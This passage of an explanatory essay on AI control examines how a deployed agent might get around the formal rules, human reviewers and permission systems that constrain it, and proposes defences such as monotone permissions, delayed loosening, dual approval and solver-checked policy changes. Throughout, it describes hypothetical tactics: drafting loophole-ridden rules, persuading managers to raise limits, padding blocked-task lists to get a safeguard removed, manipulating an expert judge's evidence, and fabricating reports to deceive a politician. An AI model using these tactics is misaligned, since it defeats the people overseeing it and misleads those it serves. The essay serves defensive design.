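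One objection is that people have to judge any formal rule informally before adopting it, so they might as well judge the AI's plans informally too. davidad replies that informal judgement varies between people and between equivalent cases, and that laws with clear limits seem to have done a lot to reduce serious wrongs. A formal rule also gives people one text to examine carefully, instead of a new plan each time.

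The world model could be wrong, so the plan uses a large set of models and requires the limits to hold in all of them. The hope is that any harmful scheme will show up as harmful in at least one model. A commenter who summarised the plan warned that an AI capable of finding an acceptable policy would also put the theorem under adversarial pressure. Such an AI might find a harmful scheme that looks harmless in every model.

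The hypothesis is still unproven, and the draft doesn't list the features. davidad also assumes that people can build a sufficiently accurate world model, which Dickson doubts. In March 2024, davidad marked the draft as largely outdated and referred readers to a later programme, Safeguarded AI. The idea of boundaries is especially hard to apply to speech, because honest advice and manipulation both reach a person as words. A rule that separates them would need some account of how the words affect the listener's thinking.

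### Writing and testing a rule

Finding out what people meant is easier with examples than with formulas. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI "formalizers" that draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for situations that satisfy the clauses but that the parties might not want. davidad's plan includes similar "elicitors". For the office budget, such a search might produce these cases:

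- The agent pays 10,000 euros on 31 January and another 10,000 on 1 February. Did the firm mean a calendar month or any period of 30 days?
- The agent signs a two-year contract for 9,000 euros a month. Does the budget cover future commitments?
- A supplier refunds 3,000 euros. May the agent spend that money again?

Only the firm can answer these questions. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article about AI-written software, calls this the central difficulty, because the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. It suggests tests and short questions to find likely misunderstandings. The firm can keep each answer as a test and run it again whenever the rule changes.

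*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for translating an instruction in ordinary language into a formal policy. The instruction and the policy should agree on whether to allow each request in every state the system can reach. A policy that is too loose can let the agent do things nobody authorised, while one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. This standard is hard to meet because the original instruction often doesn't determine what should happen in an unusual case, such as the refund.

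Proofs can help people understand a long policy. A manager can judge one of *Tether*'s proved invariants, such as "Secret data stays on the local network", more easily than how the 24 rules behind it interact.

Neither method will find a fact that the model leaves out. A search for counterexamples to the budget rule can't reveal the bank's separate fee if the model of the bank omits it. To find the fee, someone has to make real payments and compare the records with the bank statement.

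Writing a complete policy can take years. SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux, became public in 2000. When the developers of Fedora, a version of Linux, tried a strict policy for the whole system, it interfered with too many ordinary programs. In 2004 they switched to a policy that confined selected network services and left most other programs alone, then spent years extending it. Those programs did much the same thing every day, whereas an AI agent may get a new task every hour.

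### When a model drafts the rule

Language models can write policies much faster, but a draft with correct syntax may still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better, but a firm still can't treat a policy as correct just because the policy engine accepts it.

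An obvious precaution is to have a person review the draft. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how people write policies for agents, and found this arrangement in four research papers but in none of the production systems it examined. AWS Greenlight has since brought it into a commercial product. The usefulness of human review depends on whether the reviewers understand the formal rule or only read the model's explanation of it. davidad warns against relying on such explanations because they are often untrue.

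The risk is greater if the agent drafts its own rule. Suppose the office agent proposes "the total of settled payments this month must not exceed 10,000 euros". The rule looks right, but a payment may take two days to settle and doesn't count until then, so the agent could send 10,000 euros to each of five suppliers in one afternoon. Every request would comply with the rule, and a perfect proof checker would accept a proof that it did.

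*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a related failure called formal proof cheating, in which an AI meets the formal criteria by changing the axioms or definitions. A proof-carrying contract prevents this once it is in force, because the Airlock constructs the statement the agent must prove. It does not protect against definitions the agent chose before anyone signed the contract.

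A model that overlooks the delay in settlement when drafting the rule may also overlook it when looking for counterexamples, even if it isn't hostile. A hostile agent can leave that case out of its list and give a reassuring explanation. A second copy of the same model may not help as a reviewer, since it could miss the same case or have the same aim.

The firm can still use the agent's draft if people write a few short requirements themselves and define the terms. One requirement might be that the total of all payments sent, settled or not, never exceeds 10,000 euros in a calendar month. The agent then has to prove that its policy implies each requirement, and a proof checker checks the proof. The draft that limits only settled payments would fail. This protects only what the requirements cover, so a tool that the agent doesn't control has to search the rest of the draft for counterexamples.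 The firm's staff then have to judge which of those cases matter without relying on the agent.

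## How a persuasive agent could act on the people around the component

The staff who judge the agent's draft rule weigh reasons, so a good argument can change their minds, and so can a bad argument that looks good. The budget check is immune to both, because it doesn't read arguments. Let x stand for what it does read, such as the amount and the month's total, and m for whatever message the agent sends with the request. Its decision d then satisfies

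d(x, m) = d(x, m′)

for any two messages m and m′. A plea that a supplier will go bankrupt by midnight produces the same result as a blank email. This is noninterference again, with the agent's arguments in place of the firm's secrets.

A proof checker processes text that the agent wrote, but it tests only whether each step follows from earlier ones, so neither eloquence nor a year of good work can make up for a missing step. The agent can still look for bugs in either program and choose which requests to make.

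But people at the firm set the limit at 10,000 euros and can raise it. The agent can try to influence discretionary decisions like these.

### Decisions that people and models still make

| Decision | Example in the office firm | How the agent could influence it | How long a mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an exception | A manager allows one payment above the limit | It explains why the payment is urgent | One payment, which the firm may never recover |
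| Rating evidence | A clerk or a model judges whether an invoice is genuine | It selects and words the evidence | As long as the firm relies on the rating |
| Changing a rule | The finance director raises the limit or approves a new supplier | It reports what the rule has blocked | Until someone changes the rule back |
| Maintaining the system | An engineer repairs a fault or installs an update | It diagnoses the fault and suggests the repair | Until someone notices |
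| Keeping the component | The owner decides whether it is worth the trouble | It points to delays and to its own good record | Possibly for good |

Exceptions are the most frequent of these decisions, and the agent can keep asking for them. Suppose a manager wrongly approves one unjustified request in 200. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

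which passes one half at 139 requests. Real mistakes are not independent, because a manager who has refused 50 requests may become suspicious, or may stop reading them. The budget check gives the 139th request the same answer as the first, as long as the total hasn't changed. ContractWarden, which leaves the final choice of file permissions to a person, and *Kairos*, which can refer doubtful effects to one, both depend on decisions of this kind.

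The agent would gain more by persuading someone to change a rule than by persuading them to grant an exception. If it persuades the finance director to raise the limit to 50,000 euros, every payment up to the new limit will comply, and any proof of compliance will be valid.

The agent could influence engineers during maintenance, because they already ask AI for help with faulty software. An engineer repairing the component may have access to its code and passwords, and might accept a suggested fix that exempts one tool from the checks. The social engineering campaign in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity challenge similarly targeted the maintainer of an open-source project.

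An agent that wanted the component removed could make its case to the owner without lying. *Tether*'s fixed rules blocked some harmless runs, and an agent working under a similar system could list every job it had failed to finish. It could also lengthen the list: if there were several safe ways to do a job, it could pick the one that the component refuses. The owner would see only that the component kept blocking work.

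### Experts whose verdicts count as facts

A proof-carrying contract can include clauses that need a judgement no formula supplies, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" to make these judgements, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, a vision model or a human reviewer. The Airlock records the expert's verdict, and the agent's later proofs can rely on it. In the travel contract, the expert is a model that rates hotels from photos and reviews.

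In the illustration, the agent tries to get around the expert. The travel agency's partner hotel receives a 5, below the required 7. The agent asks for another rating and gets 5 again, because the Airlock returns the recorded verdict whenever the hotel and the evidence are the same. Without that precaution, an agent could repeat the question until the model's randomness produced a 7.

The agent might still be able to change the evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a description of an undesirable hotel to win it a favourable rating. The family would then get a bad hotel even though the proof of compliance was valid, because the clause is about the recorded rating, and the record shows a 7.

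Model judges in other designs have the same exposure. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* offers a way to measure it. The 2025 paper pairs a persuader model with a listener model and gives the persuader a fact with a true answer o and a false answer o\*. For example, o might be Canberra and o\* Sydney, for the capital of Australia. The persuader writes a message in favour of o\*, and the listener then answers the question. The measures are

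P = the share of facts for which the listener answers o\*

R = 1 − P

where P is the persuader's success rate and R the listener's resistance. If the listener gives the false answer for 30 facts out of 100, P is 0.3 and R is 0.7.

R depends on both the persuader and the listener. A judge that resisted last year's agent may not resist its replacement, so the firm would need to repeat the test whenever it changes either model. The test also uses facts that the listener may have learned in training. A judge deciding whether an invoice is genuine has no such knowledge and may depend entirely on what the agent shows it.

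### The AI-box experiments

People argued about this problem long before there were AI agents to test. One common proposal was to keep a powerful AI on a sealed computer, connected to the world only by a text channel, until its makers were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a smarter-than-human AI would persuade its makers to let it out. Some people told him they couldn't imagine any words having that effect, so he offered to play the AI himself.

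In each game, Yudkowsky and a volunteer "gatekeeper" talked in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to release the AI. Yudkowsky played twice in 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. He had promised the gatekeeper $10 in March and $20 in July for holding out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, played after people had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games.

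After the second game, he wrote down rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, may not consult friends, and must accept whatever test results the AI player invents. Neither player may reveal what they said.

Yudkowsky kept the games secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a real operator. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He was the persuader in all five games, and he chose the first gatekeepers because they said they couldn't be persuaded. No gatekeeper who gave in released a real AI, and in the two 2002 games giving in meant forgoing only 10 or 20 dollars, which may have made giving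 in easier.

Later amateur games had mixed results, but players decide whether to publish, so their reports can't establish a success rate. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports playing once on each side and criticises Yudkowsky's rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that game said that with a real AI they would sleep on any good argument and discuss it with other people. A firm can allow this, although the game's rules forbid it.

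The games do show that a person can sincerely expect to resist every argument and be wrong, even when the persuader is only human. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that an answer can manipulate the person who reads it. Present designs such as *Kairos* also carry this risk, because *Kairos* doesn't hold back the agent's answers to the user.

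### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide much better evidence about persuasion itself. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, and registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows each group's shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

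| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better from major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
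| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after extra training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best experts could win prizes of up to 1,000 pounds, and the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

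The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied. These correlations don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people,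 but they are worrying for a manager who approves payments, because an office agent can produce five pages of figures to support a request faster than anyone can check one of them.

An earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants had similar results. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, the density of factual claims accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between models, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while its size mattered much less. So the firm can't assume that a small, cheap agent will be unconvincing.

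The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, each participant could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than 800,000 pounds for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

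Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less for approvals than for opinions, because a manager who later regrets a payment has already made it.

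### When a reviewer questions the model

Participants in those experiments weren't trying to catch their partner's mistakes, whereas a reviewer is supposed to. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned or challenged the model's suggestions.

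When consultants challenged GPT-4's first answer, it often defended it, at first by adding statistics and analysis that supported the answer. If a consultant kept pressing, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics, which included asserting its credibility, restating its logic and talking in a friendly way about what "we" had found. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says the large amount of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

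Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concluded that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That conclusion goes further than the evidence Walsh describes, which concerns the model's tactics. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants accepted a wrong answer, or how well they would have done without the model. The consultants were also checking the model's answer by questioning the model itself. A manager who phones the supplier about an invoice is harder to wear down, because the agent doesn't control the supplier's reply.

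GPT-4, an old model by 2026, had not been told to win the argument, and more recent evidence suggests that models still argue without being asked. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five language models in everyday conversations. Virtually all of the conversations contained unprompted persuasion, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. The office agent's honest requests could therefore be as well argued as its dishonest ones, so a reviewer can't treat persuasive writing as a sign that the agent has a hidden aim.

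### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these studies tested whether an AI can get a trained operator to break a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants lost nothing by changing their opinion of a policy, and the money they gave away had come from the researchers. An operator can consult written procedures and colleagues, and could lose their job for breaking a rule. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale doesn't show how many people would knowingly do something forbidden.

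Some details are mildly reassuring. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations, and people who wouldn't volunteer might respond differently. An operator also knows that the agent is an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

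In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The experiments paired strangers for 15 minutes, whereas an office agent may work with the same manager every day. The researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They caution that the AI's lead might not hold against a persuader the audience already trusts, but in an office that trusted persuader could be the agent.

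The agent's task is also often easier than the comparison with rule-breaking suggests. The manager has the authority to approve exceptions, and the finance director to raise the limit, so the agent needs only to convince them that this is a good occasion to do so. That is much closer to changing someone's opinion about a policy than to persuading them to break a rule. Persuading an engineer to hand over the bank password would be different, and the experiments provide very little evidence about it.

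### How persuasive a misaligned agent could become

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman with a brilliant pitch is a misleading picture of AI persuasion. The essay imagines a politician whose most capable adviser is an AI. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now wants the politician to distrust a longtime human adviser.

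The AI says this in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand what the adviser opposed. The AI fabricated the report, and it wrote or amplified many of the letters. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives the weakest version. The politician has benefited from believing the AI before, and nothing distinguishes this claim from earlier surprising ones that turned out to be true.

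The essay limits its claim to falsehoods that are plausible, and doesn't expect an AI to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. It also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that different AIs may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. It answers three objections:

- To the objection that governments will be slow to adopt AI, it replies that they are adopting it already, including on the Pentagon's networks.
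- People may be stubborn, but they have strong incentives to believe an adviser that is usually right, and those who check everything will fall behind those who don't.
- Other people may try to expose the lie, but the AI filters what the politician sees, and people often keep false beliefs after others have corrected them. A second AI might speak up, but it would need both the motive and the opportunity, and the politician might not know which AI to believe.

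The last reply is the weakest. Its historical example is the tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe, but they profited from saying so. The office firm loses money when it believes a false invoice, and its bank statement doesn't pass through the agent unless the firm arranges it.

Sceptics doubt that an agent could be far more persuasive than the best humans. Famous politicians usually succeeded in one place and time, which suggests that circumstances mattered as much as skill. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to, and successful salespeople rely heavily on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Extra skill helps less in conversation than in chess, which has fixed rules and a clear result, because conversation is noisy and the other person can grow suspicious or walk away. Humans have also had a long time to evolve the ability to persuade each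 other and to resist persuasion.

One reply is that most people may be susceptible to some persuader, even though no single cult leader can win over most people. A system that could imitate the right persuader for each person would then persuade more people than any human could. That is possible, but it assumes the system can tell from what it knows about a person which approach will work on them.

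Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly support the sceptics. When the AI wrote at human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater, so the data don't suggest that it had found kinds of argument that humans can't match. Later models may be more persuasive, but so far there is no evidence of a message that would make almost anyone do almost anything.

An agent inside a firm doesn't need such a message. The sceptics' own account of good salespeople fits it well, since it can find out which of five managers approves requests fastest and ask that manager as often as its work gives it an excuse. It can also wait for checks to lapse. Suppose the office agent proposes 40 new suppliers over a year, each with tidy references. The finance director phones the first ten, finds them all genuine, and gradually stops phoning. If the 40th is fake, the component will still pay it,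 because it is on the approved list.

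## Limiting what persuasion can change

The fake supplier got onto the approved list because one person could add it and the change took effect immediately. The firm can't guarantee that no one will talk its finance director into a mistake, but it can reduce how much a single mistaken decision changes.

### Settling permissions before the agent starts

An agent can't argue its way into more access halfway through a job if nobody is able to grant it then. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes that people write a template for each kind of task. The office firm might have one that lets the agent read purchase orders and pay approved suppliers. When a task starts, the system works out the most that the agent may do:

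ceiling = template ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ data owners' rules

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which contains only what appears in every set. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling, but nothing it reads or writes during the task can raise the ceiling.

Therefore, neither instructions hidden in an invoice nor an argument the agent comes up with during the task can give it new access. However, somebody has to foresee what each task needs. If an invoice refers to a contract in a folder outside the template, the agent has to stop until a person starts a new task with wider access.

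The agent can still influence the templates through the record of its actions. Silverlock's system logs what each task did and suggests template changes from the log. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps occurring in failed tasks, and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the request, the system suggests widening the template. A person decides whether to accept each change, which applies only to later tasks. The enforcement points produce the log, so the agent can't misreport what it did, but it still chooses the actions that get logged. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

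### Permissions that only shrink

Silverlock's design also removes permissions during a task and never gives them back. If Aₜ is the set of actions open to the agent after t steps, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

so each set contains the next. The policy lists in advance which events remove which permissions. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two of a firm's ledgers every night and posts a summary to a chat channel. Once protected data reaches the agent, it can no longer contact the processor or the vendor's support desk, but it can still post the summary.

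*Tether*'s context label, which never falls during a run, has a similar effect. Silverlock adds a procedure for agents that do several things at once. After one program reads protected data, another could send it out before the new restriction takes effect. The system therefore releases the data to the agent only after every enforcement point has dropped its old decisions and confirmed the new state.

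Under this arrangement, persuading whoever is on duty to restore a permission achieves nothing, because the system has no command for doing so. But Silverlock concedes that such a broad rule also blocks harmless work. Taking permissions away can also leave a job half done. The office agent, for example, might lose its email access after paying a supplier but before sending the confirmation. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt someone who is using it.

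Work that needs a lost permission has to start again as a new task in a separate environment. Any protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless someone with the authority to lower them does so. That decision is discretionary, and the agent could try to influence it.

### Making a loosening wait

The firm will sometimes need to loosen its rules, if only to add a new supplier. The component could accept any tightening immediately but hold every loosening for seven days, during which several named people can cancel it. A plea that a supplier will go bankrupt by midnight then can't get a rule loosened any sooner. The delay also leaves time to get evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a returned phone call or a bank statement.

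It may do little to weaken the argument itself. Persuasion faded in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but they followed up with people much more than a week later.

The one-week delay also holds up honest suppliers. It barely hinders a patient agent, which can ask a week earlier, and it is useless if nobody looks at the list of pending changes. The firm could require one of the named people to confirm each change at the end of the week and let unconfirmed changes lapse.

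The waiting period needs protection as well. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to establish whether a user, O'Hara, could ever open a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that, and so on. Similarly, if the finance director can cut the waiting period to zero at once, the agent only has to persuade the director to do that. Shortening the wait must therefore count as a loosening and take seven days itself.

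### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of unjustified requests. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege would have a second person approve each request as well. Let p be the chance that the first reviewer wrongly approves a request, and q the chance that the second then approves it too. Over n attempts, the chance that at least one unjustified request gets past both is

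1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

For independent reviewers, q is also 1%. It is higher if an argument that sways one of them tends to sway the other. With p at 1% and n at 100, the results are:

| Reviewers | q | Chance per request | Chance over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1% | 63% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Two, sharing a tenth of their mistakes | 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Two, sharing half | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
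| Two, always swayed together | 100% | 1% | 63% |

A third reviewer helps only with mistakes that the first two don't share. If half of the first reviewer's wrong approvals come from arguments that would sway anyone, the risk stays at 39% or more however many reviewers the firm adds. Two managers who read the same agent-written summary are probably near the bottom of the table, and so are two copies of one model. Giving the reviewers different evidence would work better. For instance, one could check the purchase order while the other phones the supplier.

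Limiting the number of attempts can work as well as adding a reviewer. With one reviewer and 10 attempts instead of 100, the risk of a wrong approval is 9.6%, almost the same as with 100 attempts and two reviewers who share a tenth of their mistakes. With both the second reviewer and the 10-attempt limit, it is about 1%. The sandbox in a proof-carrying contract limits attempts by returning the recorded verdict when an agent asks for the same hotel rating twice. The firm also has to stop the agent from taking the same request to several approvers. If any one of five managers may approve a payment and the agent can ask them all, the chance of a wrong approval rises from 1% to about 5% per request.

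Requiring two approvals also blocks more legitimate requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, and their errors are independent, together they refuse nearly 10%. Each request also takes up two people's time.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it may be too low for people who approve actions all day. In CodeReport Global's survey of 203 coding agent users, *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Silverlock would reserve human approval for the few decisions that warrant it, because people who have to approve every step start clicking by reflex.

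### Reviewers who never talk to the agent

An agent that talks to its reviewer can answer each doubt with more statistics, as GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it. A firm can prevent this by showing the reviewer only the request. Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox comes close to this. When OpenShell refuses a network request, the agent can propose a change to the policy, which a developer reviews from outside the sandbox while the agent waits.

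NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* tells developers to judge the rule itself, which names the program, the destination, the type of request and the address, and to treat the agent's reasons as "supporting context". Developers still see those reasons, and if they reject a proposal and explain why, the agent receives the explanation and can submit a new draft. This exchange gives the agent far less room to persuade than a live chat would, but it doesn't remove the agent's influence.

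A stricter firm could hide the agent's reasons from the human reviewer altogether. The reviewer would then be more like the budget check, which gives the same result whatever message comes with a request. But the reviewer would lose honest explanations too. If a supplier's bank details changed because of a merger, the reviewer would have to learn that from the supplier or refuse the payment.

An agent that can't speak to reviewers can still choose what to request. It can split a large loosening of its constraints into forty small ones, each of which looks harmless when reviewed alone. Reviewers therefore need to see the combined effect of earlier approvals, which software can compute.

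### Checking a permission change with a solver

The firm can also ask for proof that a change stays within limits people set earlier, so that the agent's arguments for the change don't matter. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduced this approach for OpenShell in September 2026, with a tool called the policy prover. The agent doesn't have to write a proof, because a solver called Z3 does the reasoning. Given a logical formula, Z3 looks for values that make it true or establishes that there are none.

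Watson had set out the question for the solver a few months earlier, under the account name zredlined. zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, starts from a maximum policy M that a security team has approved. Let N be the policy that would result from the agent's proposal, and x any possible action, described by its program, destination, type of request and so on. The solver has to decide whether

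∃x (N(x) ∧ ¬M(x))

The solver checks whether the new policy allows any action x that the maximum doesn't. If no such action exists, the proposal stays within the maximum. Otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample, such as "this program can send data to this project's administration page". The solver treats a pattern such as "everything in this folder" as a condition on x, because the pattern covers unlimited addresses and testing them one by one would never finish.

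The design includes these test cases for agents that use GitHub:

| The maximum allows | The agent proposes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading any issue in one project | Reading issue 123 in that project | Within the maximum |
| Reading any issue in one project | Reading everything in all of the owner's projects | Exceeds it |
| Reading from any project | Sending data to any project | Exceeds it |
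| Contacting one GitHub address | Contacting every address that ends in github.com | Exceeds it |

A proposal can be within the maximum and still grant much more access than the agent needs. For example, if OpenShell denies an agent access to one issue, the agent might request access to the whole project. A second check therefore compares the proposal with the agent's existing permissions, and can send it to a person if it would greatly expand them.

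zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, reports that both checks worked in a trial in June for the kinds of network access that the trial covered. The solver couldn't yet handle some features, including rules that forbid particular actions, and it didn't approve proposals that used them. Such a check is only dependable if the policy language is simple enough for the question always to have a computable answer. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as one reason for moving OpenShell to the AWS language Cedar.

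Google has built a similar tool for CEL, a rule language. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), the tool found that a rule let privileged programs into a live system without approval, and produced a request that would have got through.

The reasons an agent gives for a change don't affect the result of a check like this. As OpenShell's design notes put it, the agent can't "rewrite its own risk story". Suppose the office firm sets a maximum budget of 15,000 euros a month and the agent proposes raising the current limit from 10,000 to 50,000. The solver might return a payment that takes the total to 20,000, which is above the maximum.

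### What the solver leaves to people

OpenShell's developers also wanted to approve some changes without a person. In a draft from May 2026, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, has the prover compare the policy before and after each proposal and report any of four changes:

- A program can reach the internal addresses where cloud computers hand out credentials.
- A program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect can reach a site for which the agent has a credential.
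- A program can use a credential at a site where it couldn't before.
- A program that could already use a credential at a site can send a new type of request there, such as one that writes data.

If the prover finds none of these and the operator has switched on automatic approval, the change takes effect in about a second. Otherwise, a person must approve it first. In a demonstration, an agent received automatic approval to fetch a public file but had to wait for permission to write a file to GitHub. The demonstration script granted that permission itself, so the test did not measure how well people judge the prover's findings.

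All four changes involve credentials, so the prover as drafted would miss a risky change that doesn't. Suppose the office agent has read the payroll file and asks to contact a stranger's website. The prover would report nothing, and the system could approve the change automatically. The maximum policy closes this gap if it lists the permitted destinations. Automatic approval is therefore much safer with both checks than with the comparison alone.

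The prover doesn't assess how serious a change is. According to OpenShell's notes, sending data to GitHub may be normal for a team that is publishing software but suspicious for one that is only analysing it. A person or another model has to judge whether the change fits the task. People also set the maximum, and if the agent persuades them to raise it, the solver will correctly confirm that many harmful proposals are within the new maximum. The firm should therefore save its slowest procedures, such as the seven-day wait and the second approval, for changes to the maximum, which should be rare enough for people to give them proper attention.

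### Correcting a rule that is wrong

A component that nobody can loosen keeps enforcing its rule even after everyone realises the rule is wrong. For example, the firm's cold store might break down on the 30th of the month and need a 3,000 euro repair when the budget is already spent. This is a serious objection, because people rarely get a rule right the first time.

It doesn't apply to a rule that is too loose, because the component accepts a tightening immediately. But many corrections tighten a rule in some ways and loosen it in others. Suppose the firm wants to limit spending to 10,000 euros in any 30 days instead of in each calendar month. The new rule forbids spending 10,000 euros on 31 January and another 10,000 on 1 February, which the old rule allows. But because no 30-day period includes both 1 January and 31 January, the new rule allows 10,000 on each of those dates, which the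 old rule forbids. The component can enforce both rules from the first day, which can only tighten the limit, and drop the old one after seven days.

If a rule is too strict, a person can still act, because the rule binds only the agent. The finance director can pay for the repair through the firm's own bank access. This works as long as someone can step in quickly enough and knows how to do the job. However, it gives the agent another way round the component, which is to persuade the director to make a payment that the agent isn't allowed to make.

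If nobody can step in quickly enough, refusing a payment may do more damage than making it. The firm then has to write the exception in advance, in terms the component can check. For example, it could set aside 3,000 euros that the agent may pay only to three listed repair firms. An agent that invented an emergency could spend this reserve, but it could not exceed it or send the money elsewhere. A general emergency override would be far more dangerous, because the agent would only have to convince someone that there was an emergency.

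The firm can also keep a slow way to loosen any rule. This exposes it to some persuasion, because no procedure for correcting mistakes can perfectly separate sound reasons from convincing false ones. But the exposure can be small. The firm might consider four changes a year and require two reviewers to approve each one. If each reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad changes, and they share a tenth of those mistakes, the chance of a wrong approval in a year is at most about 0.4%. The objection is therefore a good reason not to make rules permanent, but a much weaker reason not to make them slow to loosen. Waiting will sometimes cost the firm money.

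### Whether only a superintelligence could restrain one

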